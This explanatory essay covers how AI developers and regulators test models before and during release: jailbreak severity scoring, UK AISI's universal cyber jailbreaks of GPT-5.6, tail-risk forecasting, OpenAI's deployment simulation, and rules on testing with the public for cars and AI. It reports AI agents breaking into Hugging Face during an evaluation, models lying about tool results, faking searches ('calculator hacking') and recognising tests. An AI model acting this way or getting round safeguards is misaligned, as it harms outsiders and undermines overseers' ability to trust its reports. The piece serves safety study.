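Within days, Amazon's report reached the people who could act on it, but they disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early draft it published scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

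| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
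| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to an overall level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the overall level is 0.

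By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain, so the other three criteria wouldn't matter. Much therefore depends on who scores capability gain. A company that has just launched a model has a strong interest in a low score. It can also reach one in good faith by considering only what the finder obtained, when someone else might have obtained more. An independent tester who tried the same technique on harder tasks would produce a more reliable score.

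The scale also measures danger relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the score would have been high. Today the score would be zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak. But as public models improve, a jailbreak that enables increasing harm can keep the same low score, as long as other models enable that harm too.

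### Thirty days of records

Criminals won't report a useful jailbreak, so Anthropic has to find it in its own records. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, it keeps all traffic for 30 days, including data from business customers who use the models through other companies' services.

Someone planning an attack can split it into many requests that each look innocent. With a month of records, Anthropic can look for the pattern and find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. It says that it won't train models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes almost all of it after 30 days. In its June statement, Anthropic admitted that the policy had real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

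If a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after the attacker used the model, investigators will probably find that the conversations were deleted under the 30-day limit. Keeping conversations longer would help in such cases, but it would also leave more private information to steal or misuse. Anthropic hasn't published evidence that 30 days is the best compromise.

### The two-week preview of GPT-5.6

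In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. The limited preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

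According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was partly meant to show whether people could still do legitimate work without too many blocks and delays. OpenAI agreed to the preview as a temporary step but didn't want such a process to become normal, because it kept the best tools from defenders and many others.

OpenAI published one safety report when the preview began and another at the general release in July, so comparing them may show what it learned in between. The safeguards section of the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) contains no results from outside testers. The July report says that four private firms had been testing the safeguards since 3 June and that OpenAI had dealt with all their findings before the launch.

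UK AISI's results were more worrying. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of several rounds of safeguard testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones with more testing. It had already found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

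A criminal would probably need longer than UK AISI, which could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each message. But criminals can work for months and share what they find. These results make Anthropic's 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak less reassuring, since the testers' skill and access seem to matter much more than the number of hours.

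Other differences between the two reports are harder to interpret. In July OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users could easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Neither claim appeared in the June summary. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, or it may have described them more fully. On a set of difficult cybersecurity examples, the monitoring system caught 81.6 percent in June and 80.6 percent in July, so by this measure it hadn't improved.

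Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. The July report describes the safeguards but doesn't identify which changes came from the preview or give figures on how often the safeguards interrupted partners' legitimate work. The interruption rate would have been easy to measure. If the safeguards interrupt 5 percent of sessions, 2,000 sessions are enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

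The published evidence therefore supports extra time for expert testing more than it supports the preview itself. The private firms had started testing more than three weeks before the preview, and neither they nor UK AISI needed the other partners to have access. The delay may still have helped by giving OpenAI time to fix what the testers found.

People also judged the risk inconsistently in the two episodes. The government forced Fable 5 offline over a narrow bypass, and less than four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after testers had repeatedly found universal ones. The difference had some basis, because OpenAI had worked on the known jailbreaks before the launch and its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. But a common severity scale would have made it easier to explain why only one model was taken offline.

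### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to design a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing a model.

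BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, puts the voluntary review at 30 days. It describes the order as a weaker version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the final version disclaims any power to require developers to get a licence or advance approval.

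Ten days later, the export controls on Fable 5 required government approval for any foreign user. One person told Axios that this amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI systems.

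Thirty days should be plenty for the kind of testing that found jailbreaks in hours, but it's too short to reveal harms that build up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. The planned test also covers only hacking.

Both companies have kept their tiers. Anthropic's current models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, like GPT-5.6, to a limited set of organisations first. As of July, people who wanted more of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity abilities could verify their identity and apply to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A separate programme gave vetted organisations more help with biology. OpenAI continued to monitor both groups and block the most dangerous requests.

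### What vetted users can and can't reveal

Vetted users can do two different jobs. Glasswing's partners showed how much damage a skilled attacker might do with an unrestricted model. UK AISI and the private firms tested whether the safeguards would stop an attacker from doing that damage. A company needs both kinds of evidence, but 200 organisations with Mythos 5 would provide almost no evidence about safeguards, because they don't have Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to test.

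Neither group uses a model the way the public does. Security engineers who spend a month looking for bugs will probably never ask it whether to leave a spouse, and their testing won't show how often the classifiers frustrate biology teachers. OpenAI tries to fill part of this gap by replaying past ChatGPT conversations through a new model before releasing it.

Determined outsiders are harder to replace, because they may have months to work on one idea. A public release lets them attack the safeguards, but the company only learns what they find if its monitoring catches them.

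Adding organisations to a restricted tier means more defenders can fix more software, but it also raises the chance that an outsider gets access. Suppose each organisation has a 1 percent chance a year of letting an outsider use its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 39 percent with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200.

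A model with no outside users can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described that August. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation and wasn't using the systems being tested.

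## Predicting chatbot failures before release

The Hugging Face break-in showed that a test can harm outsiders when the model can act on the internet. A chatbot that only writes answers is easier to test safely, because a dangerous answer does no harm if only researchers read it. But tests can miss rare failures because they cover far fewer conversations than public use does. By the rule of three, 1,000 test conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, while the most popular chatbots handle billions of messages a day.

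Researchers have found ways to learn more from tests that don't expose new users to the model. A team led by Anthropic staff measured how close a model comes to failing and extrapolated from the nearest misses. OpenAI replayed old conversations through a new model and counted the bad answers.

### Measuring near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions the next time. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal and record a pass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with safety training, without using a jailbreak. When the model always chose its most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the questions got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each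 question, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each query an elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries whose probabilities are one in 1,000 and one in a billion will both look safe if a tester tries each once, but the model is a million times more likely to fail on the first.

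To forecast the worst query in a large release, they turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Taking the natural logarithm twice spreads out tiny probabilities and keeps forecasts from exceeding 100 percent, however high the score.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of S often follows a nearly straight line:

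log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

and, since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints b with the opposite sign in its last step, probably a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line before. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later study of the method, gives the formula as above. Reversing the score turns Q back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

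Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For a release with 100,000 queries, log n is about 11.5, so Q ≈ −1.41 and p ≈ 1.7 percent.

| Number of queries | Forecast chance of failure on the riskiest query |
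|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

If the company had tried each test query once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 different queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the versions of both from before their training as assistants.

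The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten). The log-normal baseline, a simpler method which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 (2.4 powers of ten). Most of the probabilities were so small that the forecasts' average error was still under two percentage points. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

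The direction of an error matters too, because a company that underestimates a risk may release a model it should have held back. The straight-line method's estimates were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

These results rest on the large assumption that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiment because the same model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast can fail even when this assumption holds. Suppose one message in 100,000 is of an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 messages has only a 1 percent chance of including one, so the line will describe the ordinary messages and the forecast will be too low. A release with a million messages will contain about ten of the risky ones.

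Schwarzer and Niekum then took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also showed that fitting the ten highest scores tends to make forecasts too high when the tail is straight. This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates, and it makes their 34 percent a poor guide to how the method would perform with real users.

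The original experiment has a second weakness. Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one exact sentence that contained the dangerous information. Answers that gave the same information in a different order didn't count. In a smaller test with sampled answers, they correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

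Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to measure the real quantity. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability that the original writes it / probability that the unsafe version writes it

If the original model is a thousand times less likely than the modified one to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The averages of these weighted counts agreed with the results of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models.

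Their measurements also show how much wording matters. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, but a 28 percent chance after another model rephrased it with much the same meaning. Angell and colleagues then successfully forecast the risk of queries they had held back, but this was a fairly easy test. They had split 25 rewordings of each question at random, so the forecast could usually draw on other versions of the same question, whereas a company has to forecast the risk of questions that nobody has asked yet.

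Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. They warn that it could make the score less meaningful, because a model might learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could also use their method after release, continually updating the forecast with real queries to estimate how much longer it can continue the deployment at low risk. This would suit a staged rollout, in which the company could use queries from each stage to forecast the risk of the next.

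### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, reuses past conversations with users. Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a tax form. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the third message, deletes GPT-5.2's last answer and has GPT-5.4 write a new one, which the user never sees. Another model grades the new answer for known kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. If OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, it grades a sample of the model's real conversations in the same way to check the simulation's forecast.

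OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studies about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the GPT-5 series.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is more careful about the timing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say they registered the first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The results therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have the improved simulation when it decided to release the model.

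The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were around a factor of ten, and one was larger. Five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show the range of errors.

| Bad behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65 | 198 | 207 |
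| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and OpenAI could have known this before GPT-5.4 gave any user a false answer. But emotional reliance became much more common when the simulation had pointed to a slight fall. Users rarely report this sort of harm, so a missed warning would be serious.

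For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. These cases come from three releases and cover only prohibited content, because the difficult prompts don't cover dishonesty. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. A company also can't know before a release which changes will be large.

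Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted failure rates no better overall than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, which is where a company most needs a forecast, but its errors elsewhere cancelled out that benefit. Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between one model and the next.

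### The calculator that looked like a search

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this behavior before the model's release. That is encouraging, but they ran the audit afterwards. The behavior was also quite common, so this one success doesn't establish that the audit would catch rare failures.

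Their forecast for the same habit in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the worst error in the table. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, but the rates still differed, so the simulation had to be at fault. OpenAI had run it with different software from the live service, a mismatch it says it has since fixed. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

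People outside OpenAI can try the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations from users who got free access to older chatbots in 2023 and 2024 in return for agreeing to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replay at a similar rate to real use. This happened even though the older chatbots had not shown the behavior in the original conversations, because the replay put GPT-5.1 in situations where it could occur.

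WildChat was much less useful for predicting behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times larger. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to learn a fair amount about rude or prohibited answers, but little about agents falsely claiming to have finished a job.

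### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled 99 to 100 percent of the traditional tests. Many were recognisable from their exam-style questions or from requests to produce a file named "solution.py".

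GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or people trying out what the chatbot could do. Replayed conversations contain few signs of being tests because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons.

A model that can spot a test may not think about it at the time, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for mentions of being tested. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones, compared with 27 percent of the time in a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer or user).

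These figures are for an older model. GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 did, according to the news site Transformer, but it writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognize tests even more often than it says. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, doubted the value of its own tests of Astra for this reason. This strengthens the case for realistic tests. But the graders also read the model's reasoning to judge whether it lied on purpose, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6. Graders could therefore miss a lie that the model never spells out, even if the model doesn't realize that a replay is a test.

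### Pretend tools for coding agents

An agent that edits files and sends requests is much harder to replay than a chatbot. If OpenAI connected an unreleased agent to live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. If it used crude imitations of those systems, the agent might behave differently or recognise the test. One commenter in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect it is being tested, even in real use.

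OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tried to open a file, this model generated what the file would probably have contained. To make its replies realistic, the researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. A judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A different judge might still tell the two apart, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation against this one.

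The team used these sessions to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Employees' coding sessions predict a model's behaviour inside the company well, but they are less informative about public use, where an agent will meet far more confused instructions and badly organised files.

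### Failures rarer than one in 200,000

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. OpenAI could lower the limit by replaying more conversations, which takes more computing power but exposes nobody to the new model. With 20 million conversations instead of 200,000, the limit would be about one in 20 million, though the graders would also have to make very few mistakes.

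A company could also choose conversations that are more likely to reveal failures. OpenAI has described a tool named LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth examining. Picking risky conversations finds more failures per test, but the company must then correct for the selection before it can say how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Another approach is to work towards a rare failure in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, make small changes to them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach behaviour that about one random prompt in 100,000 would produce. They used as few as 200 prompts for an estimate and didn't need access to the model's inner workings.

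Eshra and colleagues studied overlong or repetitive answers to strings of words generated by a formula. They state that their probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use. A behaviour that occurs once in a million random strings could occur once in a thousand requests for help with a letter, or never.

It would make sense to combine the approaches by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolating below OpenAI's limit. Williams and colleagues mention sampling methods of this kind as future work. The rare kinds of message that Schwarzer and Niekum worry about would still be a problem, since a replay can't include kinds that aren't in the sample.

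### What old conversations leave out

People also change what they ask when a new model can do more. If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, the previous month's conversations will contain hardly any requests to send one. For GPT-5.4, the change in users' messages caused smaller prediction errors than the faulty simulation did, but GPT-5.4 was similar to GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a big jump in ability.

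The replay also stops after one answer. It would probably have revealed the flattery in the 2025 GPT-4o update, which showed up in single answers, as long as a grader was looking for it. It couldn't have shown how a user would reply after being flattered, or what they would believe two months later. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but it was measuring how often bad answers occur. It didn't measure whether a simulated user would come to depend on a chatbot as a real one does, which is much harder to determine.

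OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. People may well use a temporary chat to discuss an affair, or attach a file to ask about a medical scan, so the sample probably contains too few of the conversations where a bad answer would do the most harm.

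Replaying people's conversations with an old model can help reveal a fault in the new one without those people receiving its answers. The public still supplies the test material, though. A company with no earlier chatbot has no conversations of its own to replay, and even OpenAI needs real use after each release to find out whether its forecasts were right.

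## Rules on testing with the public: China, the European Union and the United States

Companies need real use to check their forecasts, but the law can set requirements they must meet first. In the European Union, carmakers need approval before they sell driver-assistance software. In the United States, they certify their own cars and correct defects afterwards. China approves cars before sale, and since 2025 it has also tried to control software updates for cars already sold.

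### China's restriction on testing through updates

On 29 March 2025 three people died in the crash of a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car whose driver-assistance system had been on until moments before. According to preliminary findings, the driver took over and the car hit a roadside pole seconds later at 97 kilometres an hour.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers on 16 April. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025), carmakers could no longer "test and improve" driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. Reuters had seen a transcript of the meeting, which one attendee confirmed. The European Transport Safety Council titled its summary *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

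The ministry's public statements were milder. It confirmed that the meeting had explained requirements published in February. On its website, it told carmakers to test their systems rigorously, define their limits and describe them honestly (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*). Xalq qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector* reported that what appeared to be the meeting's minutes called for a halt to public testing, but the source was a screenshot from social media, which is weak evidence.

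The crash probably made the ministry firmer, but the February notice had set the rule a month earlier. Before the crash, Tesla had already paused a trial of its software in China while it waited for approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025).

### What the Chinese notice requires

The notice, which the ministry issued jointly with China's market regulator, is less strict than a ban. The law firm CMS explains its categories in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. If an update leaves a car's main technical parameters unchanged, the company only has to file the details with the regulators before going ahead. An update that changes those parameters also needs a permit first, as does any update to automated driving functions, where the car does more than assist the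 driver. An update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall.

The registered parameters now include details of the driver-assistance system, so many new features will probably need a permit. It's less clear whether a company needs one when it retrains a neural network without changing the listed functions, even though the car might then behave quite differently.

Before installing an update, the company must tell the owner what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and the owner must confirm. The company doesn't have to say how much testing the software has had, so an owner can agree to an update without knowing that it is experimental.

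The notice also provides for supervised testing after a model has gone on sale. According to an official explanation published in China Electronics News (2025), a company first gets approval to sell the model and then sends the market regulator a plan for "in-depth testing". The plan covers what the company will measure, how it will protect consumers and what it will do in an emergency. Testing normally lasts up to 24 months. During that time, the company should look for unidentified hazards and try to reproduce failures that have already happened on the road.

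The Chinese government's technical guidelines on product approval, recalls and software updates tell companies to test during the early period of mass sales. China is therefore trying to supervise testing on products already on sale rather than end it. The official explanation sets no maximum number of cars, so the testing may not be limited to a small canary release.

In China, companies must report an accident within 48 hours, or within 24 if it injures or kills someone or has a major social impact. Every quarter they must report how many cars have the system, how many hours and miles people have driven with it on, and how often it shut itself off after detecting a failure. Regulators there should therefore be able to calculate failure rates, which American regulators can't do from crash reports under the Standing General Order. The reports go to the two regulators, so outsiders can't check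 the calculations unless somebody publishes the data.

The notice contains no penalties of its own, so regulators have to rely on older laws. For example, according to CMS, a company that fails to file required information and then ignores an order to correct it can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (very roughly $7,000 to $28,000). That is trivial for a large carmaker, but losing permission to sell a model would matter much more.

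### Carmakers' response and the later standards

Carmakers still use selected testers. In November 2025, less than seven months after the ministry's meeting, XPENG (2025) said it would invite "pioneer users" to try its new driving software by the end of December, before a full rollout to its top models in early 2026. This plan would be compatible with the notice if XPENG had filed the update and obtained any permit it needed.

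In August 2025, China's market regulator and industry ministry published a further draft notice (SAMR and MIIT, 2025). Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* reported that the notice would forbid companies from sending users software without thorough testing or using updates to hide defects. The draft also singled out companies that update frequently for extra inspections. Frequent updates can be a sign of careless development or of a company fixing faults quickly, so inspectors would need to look at what the updates do.

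In September, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s, nearly a third of those it had delivered. According to Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, the cars could fail to recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations while navigation assistance was on. Navigation assistance follows a route and can change lanes, but the driver must still supervise. Xiaomi fixed the cars with an over-the-air update, almost six months after the crash. Some of the cars dated from February 2024, so some customers had long been driving with the defect.

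China issued its first mandatory safety standard for driver assistance in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers data recording, driver training and how the car communicates with the driver, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). If a driver repeatedly misuses the system, the car must disable it for at least 30 minutes.

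Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) explains that the standard applies to new models seeking approval. About 61 million cars in China had driver assistance by August 2026, so the standard will take years to reach most of the cars on the road. A separate standard for more highly automated cars follows on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

There is little evidence yet on whether these rules have reduced crashes. China recalled 39 percent fewer vehicles in 2025 than in 2024, but the total covers every kind of defect. Thirteen of the recalls used over-the-air updates and covered 1.756 million vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A rise in such recalls could mean worse software or a regulator better at finding defects.

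Regulators don't seem to think the problem is solved. The newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported that in July 2026 the ministry again told carmakers to test new technology more thoroughly and strengthen their safety assessments of driver assistance. In August, four government departments began a year of inspections, according to CCTV's *Four Departments Launch Special Campaign to Improve Production Conformity and Quality* (2026).

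Changes in use will also complicate comparisons of crash numbers. Gasgoo cites a Changan executive who put the share of cars with city navigation assistance at 20.9 percent and usage below 6.3 percent. When the carmaker BYD promised to cover the cost of accidents during automatic parking, use of that feature rose from 21 to 93 percent. BYD has since offered a one-year guarantee for city navigation assistance. If use of that system rises similarly, crashes with it on could increase even as the software improves.

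### Real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way outside a sandbox (a government-run testing scheme). The article covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can get credit.

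A company that wants to test software for ranking job applications, for example, must send a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The test can last six months and can be extended once, for six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and an employer must be able to disregard or reverse the software's decisions.

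Article 61 requires each participant's informed consent before the test begins. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected length and possible inconvenience. It must also explain how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded, and that people can refuse or leave. It must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Clicking "install" on a beta with a long set of terms would not meet these requirements.

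A participant can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the company to delete their personal data permanently. Work the company has already done with the data remains valid. The main exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people involved, and the authorities must delete their data afterwards.

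These protections make the test data less representative. People who agree to a test are a self-selected group, and those who have a bad experience may be more likely to leave. If they also have their data deleted, the company may find it harder to investigate the failures that drove them away. Letting people leave seems worth this loss of information, but the company should count withdrawals and report them with its results.

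The company must report any serious incident, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. It must also reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

A public beta usually falls outside Article 60 because the article applies only before a company places the system on the market or puts it into service. Under the Act, supplying a product for use in the course of business counts as making it available on the market even if the product is free, and calling it a beta doesn't change that. The company then has to meet the rules for products on the market rather than the testing rules.

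ChatGPT and similar chatbots generally aren't high-risk systems under Annex III, so their users don't get Article 61's protections when a company tests a new model on them. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models include reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but not asking each user for consent to a test.

These articles also don't cover driver assistance, because the Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's older vehicle-approval laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate route for real-world tests of AI in such products, based on written agreements with interested countries. It also proposed extending Article 60 to some other regulated products, such as medical devices.

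The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 60 and 61. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay concerns a different chapter from the one containing the testing articles, so until December 2027 a company could arguably face stricter conditions for testing a hiring tool than for selling it.

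### Recalls and incident reports in the United States

No American agency approves a car before it goes on sale, and no federal standard sets a minimum level of performance for a Level 2 system such as Tesla's. If a carmaker decides that a car has a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must then notify owners and fix the problem for free. Tesla's recalls of FSD Beta followed this process, so calling the software a beta didn't exempt it from the law on defects.

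The five days begin only when the company decides that a defect exists, and it can spend months analysing crashes before then. NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, but its inquiry into FSD's crashes in poor visibility shows how slow this can be.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI model failures. The June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary review before release. California and New York have passed their own laws, which cover a small number of very serious events.

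California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

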